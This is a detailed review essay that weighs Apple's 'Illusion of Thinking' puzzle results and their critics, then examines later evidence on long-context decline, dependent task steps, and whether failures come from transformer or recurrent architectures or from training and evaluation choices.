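In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known claim that reasoning models run into a scaling limit. They tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size and found that accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, concluded that such models were very unlikely to lead to human-level AI, though it conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Critics replied within days that the evaluation had caused the collapse. Later tests support the critics on one puzzle and Apple on another.

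### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell. Checkers can slide or jump but never move backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving the top block of a stack.

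| Puzzle | Size N | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Actor-agent pairs | Grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with N | About 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and capped the output of the Claude and DeepSeek models at 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each answer, which counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

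A score of zero on 25 samples is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 13%, by the Wilson interval. The researchers also kept only answers that followed the requested format. Their reported scores for R1 include 18.2% and 44.1%, which are impossible with exactly 25 graded answers, so the number of graded answers evidently varied.

Two other findings made the paper's conclusion seem stronger. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most of their token budget remained. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of "a fundamental scaling limitation". They also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes.

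### Whether a Hanoi answer fits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a short reply that Lawsen credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. It argues that large Hanoi puzzles need answers longer than the output limit, that the grader could not distinguish a model that was unable to finish from one that chose to stop, and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

The first objection is easy to check. Each move, written as a disk and two pegs, takes about 10 tokens, so the final list of moves for N disks takes about 10(2^N − 1) tokens.

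| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Lawsen puts the largest puzzle whose solution fits within the token cap at 12 to 13 disks. A 12-disk solution leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning, while a 13-disk solution fits only if a move takes fewer than eight tokens. The cap therefore made the largest puzzles impossible, but most of the models failed before reaching nine disks.

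The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain those earlier failures too, but it relied on a calculation that Lawsen later corrected. The calculation assumed that a model rewrites its complete list of moves at every step, so that the output grows with the square of the number of moves. A puzzle with N disks would then take about 5 × 4^N tokens, and a 64,000-token budget would run out between six and seven disks, close to the observed collapse. The assumption was plausible because Apple's prompt asked for the complete list whenever a model explored a solution, but commenters pointed out that the models do not do this on large puzzles.

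He now argues that the models chose to stop early. He cites an attempt to reproduce the result, posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to keep the answer short. A grader that marks such an answer as a failed solution misses the model's stated reason for stopping. However, stopping early does not by itself produce a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues report wrong moves. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. Early stopping may still explain some failures at 10 to 12 disks, where the lists are much longer.

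A constant error rate per move doesn't fit these figures either. If the rate were constant and the first mistake typically came at about move 45, a model would get through 31 moves only 50% to 60% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though he says he ran too few trials for a strong statistical result. The test also measures a different ability, since a model can reproduce the recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi, a standard textbook exercise, without being able to carry out thousands of moves itself. Apple's experiment with the algorithm in the prompt supports this distinction, because knowing the method didn't help the models apply it.

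### Apple's revision

Shojaee and colleagues answer their critics in an appendix to the November 2025 version of the paper. They removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also ran R1 with the randomness in its word choice turned off, to test whether that randomness had made the long answers go wrong.

With random sampling turned off, R1 still collapsed, and on two puzzles it did so earlier. Its score fell from 18.2% to about zero on Hanoi with eight disks, and from 44.1% to about zero on Blocks World with four blocks. The researchers conclude that random sampling did not cause the collapse. However, Pipis and colleagues found that turning off randomness makes small models trained to imitate R1 repeat themselves endlessly, so the extra failures on Blocks World may come from such loops.

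The wording of the prompts may also matter. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that called for the "minimum" sequence of moves. Finding that is much harder than finding any valid sequence, which was all the simulator required. The prompt in the revised paper doesn't contain the word "minimum". But the paper also prints a reasoning trace for a two-disk Hanoi puzzle in which Claude refers to an instruction to find the minimum sequence, and the printed Hanoi prompt has no such instruction. Claude may have misstated the prompt, or the printed prompts may differ from some of those the models received.

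### Hanoi without the long answer

If long answers caused the Hanoi failures, splitting the puzzle into short requests should remove them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of three to ten disks. Each request asked for only a few moves, starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. There were only 10 trials per setting, and even ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. But the failures began at about the same number of disks as in Apple's study, with a different model and much shorter answers.

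The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked worse, and trouble started at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, repeated the single-answer test with up to eight disks and a cap of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and the cap cannot have been the cause because it cut off none of the answers. They then connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to software that kept track of the disks, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after every move. This should have helped if the models were losing track of the disks, but they failed with fewer disks than before, often by returning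 to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which the models failed is uncertain, but the evidence that the cap did not cause the single-answer failures is firmer.

### A million correct moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode. For each move, their software sent a separate request containing the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and collected answers until one led every other by three votes.

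If a single reply is right with probability p, independently of other replies, and all the wrong replies agree, the chance of getting s steps right with a winning margin of k votes is

S = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

Meyerson and colleagues report errors in roughly one reply in a thousand. At that rate, accepting the first reply at every step would give practically no chance of completing 20 disks. Requiring a reply to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The calculation works only if errors are largely independent. A check on 10,000 sampled steps supported this assumption, as no step went wrong in both of two runs.

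The error rate per step also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Even without voting, a system that made one error per thousand steps would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time. The original task was therefore probably hard because of the long sequence, not the individual moves in larger puzzles.

This does not refute Apple's result, because the software supplied the strategy, carried the position forward and corrected mistakes, whereas Apple tested whether a model could do all of this in one answer. The stepwise tests that failed differed from Meyerson's in several ways. Su and colleagues, for example, gave the model its full history of moves, did not use voting and did not supply the strategy. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes in a conversation lead to more mistakes, which suggests that the history contributed to the failures.

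Pushkin and Abbé (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *LEAD*, a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. They gave models the same strategy under three arrangements: one long answer, repeated restarts from the latest position, and a separate request for every move. Separate requests generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

The output limit made Tower of Hanoi puzzles of 13 or more disks impossible, so Apple was right to remove them. The failures at around eight disks are real failures of the models tested. They show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one answer, even when they had the algorithm.

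### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing puzzles is correct. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the rule that a boat holding four or more people can take any number of pairs across, but a smaller boat holding k people can take at most 2k − 1 pairs. The limit is three pairs for a two-seat boat and five for a three-seat boat. Apple used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, so no model could have scored above zero on puzzles with six or more pairs.

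In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues say that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at six pairs, where a solution needs a four-seat boat, and that these puzzles are less suitable for testing planning. They don't say plainly that the original versions had no solution. But they correctly point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists.

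Those early failures were genuine. The paper prints part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on a puzzle with just two pairs, where neither output length nor boat size caused the failure. Claude rejects several legal positions because it overlooks an agent who is present, then accepts an illegal one and declares the puzzle solved.

But not all models of this kind fail in the same way. On solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with two-seat boats, including on the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat, where it also used the most tokens.

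The success with 100 pairs required little planning, because the boat had four seats. Two pairs can cross together, and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so this never breaks the rule, and the model can get everyone across in 197 trips by repeating it. In a three-seat boat, two pairs can't travel together, so the pattern doesn't work and the solver has to find one of a few valid sequences of crossings.

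The zeros from six pairs upward were thus entirely an artefact, but the failures at three pairs were real. Gemini's results make an architectural explanation for the three-pair failures unlikely. They also show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, since five pairs can be harder than 100. Accuracy plotted against the number of pairs can therefore drop and recover for reasons unrelated to length.

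### Checker Jumping and Blocks World

Critics found no impossible puzzles in Checker Jumping, and its answers are far too short to reach the output limit: a puzzle with four checkers on each side needs only 24 moves. The collapse on this puzzle therefore seems to be a real failure. However, in the experiment that supplied models with an algorithm, the Hanoi algorithm gave the moves directly, while the Checker Jumping algorithm tried every possible move and backtracked from dead ends. A model following the Checker Jumping algorithm would still have to search for the solution, so its failure does not show that it could not execute known steps.

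Pushkin and Abbé supplied a real strategy, with rules for recognising moves that lead to a dead end. They tested GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort, along with reasoning versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models almost always got most moves right, but they got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors more likely on those steps, because the majority settles on the wrong answer. Meyerson's formula therefore requires p, the probability that a single attempt at a step is correct, to be above 0.5.

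o4-mini made most of its mistakes when updating the board after choosing a move. It tended to drop a checker from a long run of reds, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long run of blues. To correct these errors, the researchers had the models predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions and combined the predictions for the current move. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers a side, which take 323 moves each. That is far more than Apple's original 24 moves, but the models were newer and had much more help, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have improved.

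Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, so their architecture may contribute to this failure. But the difficult steps were largely different for each model. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest, but did not test, that giving each checker its own number might prevent the errors, as the numbered disks seem to do in Hanoi. If it worked, much of the drop would come from how the board is written.

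None of these follow-up studies retested Blocks World. The collapse at about 30 blocks may be real, but it is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is computationally hard for any solver to find.

### Why models reasoned less

Reasoning length did fall in several models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop in Gemini's average number of tokens per request on Hanoi puzzles beyond its ability, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time. So the model was not simply shortening its output because the full list of moves would be too long.

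The fall in token use does not show that the models had reached a fundamental limit. When two copies of Gemini worked together, they kept using many tokens on the puzzles they failed to solve. In Apple's own data, the fall was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning shapes how long a reasoning model continues before it answers, so a model trained to persist might not show the same fall. It might not solve more puzzles either, since the Gemini pairs mostly repeated themselves without making progress.

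### From failed puzzles to an architectural limit

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an alternative to a collapse of reasoning. They propose that small errors in attention add up over a long task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When that number is two, the accuracy on a task of length c is

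1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

For illustration, if r were 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk doubles the length of a Hanoi solution, so accuracy would fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero as three disks are added, even though nothing about the model changes suddenly.

The researchers tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including Hanoi. It usually fit well, though it failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Even if they are, the noise rate differs between models. Pro did markedly better than Flash throughout, so the point of collapse is not fixed for all transformers. Perfect accuracy on such tasks is also theoretically possible, given unlimited numerical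 precision and enough intermediate steps.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) argues for an architectural ceiling. Without tools, the twelve models it tested fell below 50% accuracy after 19 to 31 steps on tasks that require tracking a changing state. Further training on ideal solutions raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. This evidence is more relevant than a single accuracy curve because it tests whether training helps, but the failure of one training method does not show that every method would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect score on 31-move Hanoi puzzles also suggests that any such ceiling depends heavily on the task.

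The puzzles are also a narrow basis for judging reasoning in general. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's paper with later mathematical successes, including an OpenAI reasoning model's solution to a famous open problem in May 2026. A model can evidently find a difficult proof and still be unreliable at writing out hundreds of routine moves.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) tests the role of architecture more directly by comparing small models of different designs on the same four puzzles. It found that performance depended more on the puzzle than on the architecture or earlier training. On Blocks World, one model solved 75% of ten-block puzzles, which were larger than those it had trained on, while GPT-2 solved none beyond its training range. No model learned River Crossing.

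*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) shows why a single trained model is not enough for such a comparison. The paper trained Mamba, a recurrent design, to solve Hanoi puzzles of up to eight disks using a tool for looking up earlier text. On 12 disks, its token accuracy was always at least 99.75%, but the share of puzzles it solved varied with the random seed used in training. A 12-disk solution in the paper's format takes more than 385,000 tokens, so an error rate of 0.25% means almost a thousand wrong tokens.

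## Declines that survive controls, and what ties them to an architecture

Some declines, such as the failures on eight-disk Hanoi puzzles, remain after an evaluator has ruled out cut-off answers, altered inputs, missing runs and faulty grading. There is also good evidence that longer inputs can make a model worse at tasks it does well with short inputs. Testing whether the architecture causes such a decline takes a different kind of experiment.

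### Longer inputs with the evidence intact

When a model fails on a long input, researchers often blame retrieval, meaning that the model did not find the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length does harm even when the model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between.

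Three of the researchers' four tasks came from the standard benchmarks GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. In the fourth, the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds three of them. To check retrieval, they asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only a word-for-word match.

| Model and task | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, 30,000 tokens | Exact recitation, no padding | Exact recitation, 30,000 tokens |
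|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, variable sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B, variable sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 70.6% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 84.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 54.1% | 33.8% | 97.4% | 68.5% |
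| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 34.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 91.0% |

Llama's MMLU result is the clearest evidence. The model recited the text perfectly on 97% of questions at both lengths, yet its accuracy fell by 24 points, or from 51% to 19% after correction for guessing. On variable sums, failed recitations could explain at most about 17 of the 85 lost points. Llama's GSM8K result is much weaker evidence, because accuracy fell by 12 points and recitation fell by 10.

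The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues also tested more neutral kinds of padding. In one condition they used only spaces, and in another they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. In a third they put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence and the question next to each other. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of padding in each condition.

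| Padding | Variable sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Masked padding between evidence and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Spaces before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |

Mistral lost 8 to 34 points with masked padding and 8 to 17 with the spaces in front. Du and colleagues conclude that "the sheer length of the input alone can hurt LLM performance". The experiments come close to showing this but don't quite isolate length. Masked padding still puts the evidence far from the question, and putting the spaces in front still leaves 30,000 of them for the model to attend to. No condition removed both the distance and the distraction. Masked padding in front of everything would remove both, and it should change almost nothing,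 because Llama and Mistral represent position by the distance between tokens. My guess is that distance caused the losses with masked padding and that the spaces caused them when they were in front.

Du and colleagues connect the masked result to earlier work on how position is handled in training. A model that rarely sees related passages 30,000 tokens apart during training may handle that distance badly, and more suitable training could help.

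The failures look genuine. In one printed example, x1 is given as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly restated all of this, then answered that it could not find x3 because the value of x2 was missing.

The decline was much smaller in the commercial models, which the researchers tested with spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at every length. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points at 30,000 tokens and Gemini gained 6. The exception was Claude, whose MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing would earn 25%, so many of Claude's replies probably contained no readable answer, and the drop may well be an artefact. Claude's published scores for variable sums also match its HumanEval scores to the decimal at every length, which suggests a copying error.

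As a remedy, the researchers had the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could therefore retrieve the evidence from the long prompt and use it once the padding was gone. I'd treat the length effect as real for these two small models. But they are old, the researchers ran each experiment only once, and the results for GPT-4o and Gemini give little reason to expect a loss of this size in every model.

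### More dependent steps at similar context lengths

Longer tasks usually involve both more text and more steps that depend on each other. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two. In this benchmark, a coding agent can use a working web application but can't see its code. The agent has to restore features that the researchers removed from a second copy. Restoration depth is the number of missing features in a chain where each depends on the ones before it. For example, the feature for editing a card depends on the feature for creating one.

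Nine models attempted 300 tasks at depths from 1 to 8. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% at depth 1 to 64% at depth 8, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 96% to 32%. Restoring the original code made every task pass the same checks, so all of them were solvable, unlike the larger River Crossing puzzles.

Across all nine models, average success fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. The median prompt, averaged over the steps of each run, grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth happened by depth 4, but success kept falling afterwards. Kim and colleagues then compared runs with similar prompt sizes.

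| Average prompt (tokens) | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 82.6% | 65.0% | 48.1% | 24.2% |
| 80,000 to 120,000 | 77.0% | 43.4% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000 to 200,000 | 54.5% | 33.9% | 30.0% | 23.1% |

Success falls as depth increases in every row, so longer prompts can't be the whole explanation. Success is also lower with larger prompts at most depths, but this is hard to interpret because each row contains a different mix of models and an agent largely determines its own prompt size, for instance by reading more when it gets stuck. When Kim and colleagues compared runs on the same task, success was slightly higher with larger prompts (a correlation of +0.11).

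Compounding explains a good deal of the decline. A task passes only if the whole chain works, and eight independent repairs with an 83.4% chance each would all succeed 23.4% of the time. That is almost exactly the observed average, but the match is partly luck, because the models differ in ability and averaging over unequal success rates should give a somewhat higher figure. Opus 5 did much worse than compounding predicts from its score at depth 1, since 96% per repair would give 72% at depth 8. But that 96% comes from 50 tasks, so the true rate could be as low as 87%, which would give about 33%.

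The agents also put less work into each feature as the chains grew, inspecting the working application about 35 times per missing feature at depth 1 and 8 times at depth 8. The decline is real, but these results don't show that the architecture causes it, because different instructions or training might change how often the agents inspect the application.

### One design at three sizes

One way to test a suspected architectural limit is to look for a model of the same design that doesn't have it. Verma did this with the tracking task that Qwen3-8B had failed, in which the model has to follow six dependent updates to a variable, scattered through a long text. He ran it on two larger Qwen3 models, with 30 trials at each length.

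| Input length (tokens) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 16,000 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 28,000 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Truncated inputs or wrong position settings would probably also have lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on the retrieval and common-words tests, but it did well on both at the same lengths. The grader, though, accepted a tracking answer only if it followed a specified marker, so a model that tracked the variable correctly but omitted the marker would have failed. Counting the missing markers in the stored outputs would settle whether this happened.

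The 14B model succeeded at six-step tracking with 16,000 tokens, so the shared design doesn't make the task impossible at that length. A limit could still depend on the number of layers or the width of the model, which vary within the family.

Verma points out that the results don't establish a general rule about model size either. He tested three models, one at each size, on a single task. They may have differed in training as well as size, so perhaps a better-trained 8B model would pass too. The larger models also scored perfectly, so the test could not show a decline that had already begun, and he did not test them beyond 28,000 tokens.

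### Four levels of comparison

Verma also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid that combines recurrent layers with attention. It solved all 30 tracking problems at 2,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 28,000 tokens. The task doesn't require a hybrid, since Qwen3-14B has only ordinary attention and did just as well through 28,000 tokens. So although theory suggests that hybrids can represent state-tracking problems that fixed-depth transformers can't, these results don't establish that the recurrent layers helped. The two smaller models also differ in generation, size, training and tokenizer.

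Verma sorts such comparisons into four levels, each of which supports a stronger claim than the one above it in the table.

| Level | What the evaluator keeps the same | What a difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Neither the model nor the software | The two complete systems behave differently |
| Controlled operational | Engine, hardware, workload and metric | One model does better in this setup |
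| Matched comparative | Also model family, size, training and tokenizer | The remaining design difference is a plausible cause |
| Causal ablation | Everything except one component | That component causes the difference |

The tracking comparison between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B is only a boundary result, because the models ran on different versions of the engine. Verma's memory comparison is at the controlled operational level, because both models ran with the same engine version, graphics card and memory setting. The engine had room for 221,056 stored tokens with Qwen3-8B and 841,632 with the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. The hybrid is expected to fit more tokens because its recurrent layers don't keep a separate record of each one, but other differences between the models may contribute.

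He also compared how fast the models read long prompts. The original test used two engine versions, so he repeated it using only one. At 28,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B processed 179,737 tokens per second and the hybrid processed 34,835. That is surprising because recurrent layers should have the advantage on long inputs.

A rough calculation suggests another explanation. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 180,000 tokens per second through 8 billion parameters would need nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the test ran on a single H100 card, as the memory test did, that is about three times the card's peak speed at the usual 16-bit precision. The engine may have recognised repeated text and reused stored results for Qwen3-8B. Running two models on the same engine doesn't guarantee that it does the same work for both.

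A causal ablation would require training two models on the same data and at the same size, one with the recurrent layers and one without. Few outsiders can afford to do this with large models. It is practical with small models, but the researcher then has to choose the training settings.

### A learning rate that the search missed

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, show how much those settings can matter. They studied a recall task in which a model reads a list of key-value pairs of tokens, then has to give the values for several of the keys. Arora and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that recurrent models could solve this task only if their width (how many numbers represent each token) was roughly equal to the length of the sequence, which looks like a limit of a fixed-size memory.

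Okpekpe and Orvieto suspected the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They tested models with one or two layers and six widths from 64 to 2,048, on sequences of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs. They trained each combination at more finely spaced learning rates than the earlier study had used, with three random seeds. The project took more than 3,000 training runs.

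Two-layer transformers did well across a wide range of learning rates. Two recurrent designs, Mamba and Hyena, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow range. The earlier search could miss that range because it lay between two of the tested values. With the finer search, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width; a single-layer model with a width of 64, for example, handled 256 tokens. Hyena also improved, but a single-layer version still needed a width of 1,024 for the same sequences. Better tuning therefore removed Mamba's apparent limit but left a real gap for Hyena.

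Poorly chosen learning rates are a particular danger when every point on a curve is a newly trained model. If the range of workable learning rates narrows or moves as sequences get longer, a fixed set of rates will eventually miss it. Accuracy will then drop from nearly perfect to nearly zero between two neighbouring lengths, as if the model had reached its memory capacity.

Equal parameter counts don't make a comparison fair either, as the researchers' results on copying strings show.

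| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Mamba gets a perfect score on copying when it is made wider. Someone who enlarged it only by adding layers, even to the transformer's size, would wrongly conclude that it can't copy.

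Single-layer tests mislead in the opposite direction. On the recall task, a one-layer transformer scored 2% and a one-layer Mamba scored 99%. Adding a small convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours, raised the transformer's score to 99%. This causal ablation identifies what the one-layer transformer lacked. But a transformer with two ordinary layers also solves the task, so the result has little bearing on practical transformers, which have dozens of layers.

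Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two families differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. Their small synthetic tasks don't support a conclusion that broad. A narrow range of workable learning rates is a drawback of a design because it makes training harder and more expensive, but it isn't an architectural limit, since better training removes the failure. DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, was about as stable as a transformer in their tests.

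### Unequal preparation for the test

Differences in training data can also be mistaken for differences in design. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

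The researchers suspected that the newer models had been trained more on material that resembled the tests. They therefore trained every model on the same extra data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The remaining difference between old and new models was small and not statistically significant.

They also recreated the gap deliberately by giving the extra training to copies of the older models. The copies gained a similar lead over the originals, and the lead vanished once the originals had the same training. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models showed no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. So familiarity with the format probably mattered more than memorised answers.

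None of these tests used long inputs, but the same thing could easily happen in a context-length sweep. Qwen3.5-9B may simply have had more practice than Qwen3-8B at tracking facts through long texts. An evaluator could train both models on the same long tracking problems and repeat the sweep. If Qwen3-8B then passed at 16,000 tokens, its original failure would have come from too little practice. If it still failed, the case for an architectural limit would be somewhat stronger, though another training method might succeed. Suitable practice data doesn't exist for every task, and as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note, the extra training adds to the cost of evaluation.

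An older dispute between two groups that both studied transformers shows how training choices can change the slope of a scaling trend. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best size for a language model grows with the computing budget C as C^0.88. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the exponent at about 0.5. If the budget grows 100-fold, the best model size grows 58-fold under the first estimate and about 10-fold under the second.

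Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the higher estimate and then corrected its causes one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent from about 0.85 to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Correcting the way the learning rate decays later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the training settings for each model size brought it to about 0.5.

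These faults distorted the slope because they affected small models most. For example, leaving out the last layer excluded about 10% of the computation in the largest models and about 90% in the smallest.

### What a proof about memory covers

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of training settings because it holds however the model is trained, though only under its own assumptions. *Repeat After Me* proves that models with a fixed-size state can't copy arbitrarily long strings. The proof assumes that the state has a finite number of possible values, that all strings of a given length are equally likely, and that the copy must be exact. It allows the model any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token.

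With an alphabet of D symbols there are D^L strings of length L, and a model whose state has M possible values can copy at most M of them. The chance of a correct copy is therefore at most

M / D^L

The paper gives the example of a state made of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so this state can hold about 2,000 random tokens. Beyond that, every additional token divides the highest possible success rate by 50,000. A proved limit can thus cause a real, sudden drop in the success rate, and the size of the state determines the latest point at which the drop can occur.

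Models can fail long before they reach this bound. The researchers trained Mamba to copy strings of up to 50 letters, and its accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A random letter carries only 4.7 bits, so even the example state could hold about 6,800 letters, and the bound can't have caused the failure. Mamba had probably learned a method that worked only at the lengths it was trained on. The drop also looks steeper because a copy counted as correct only if the whole string was right.

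Large Mamba models trained on ordinary text also failed early. None could copy 300 tokens of text with the words shuffled, although the researchers note that their states could in principle hold the input.

Other experiments in the paper connect the failures with memory, even though the bound isn't responsible. The researchers compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, using models of similar sizes trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. This is close to a matched comparison in Verma's terms. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at looking up a number in a phone book with 70 or more entries. Shuffling the words of a text, which makes it harder to compress, also hurt Mamba more than Pythia.

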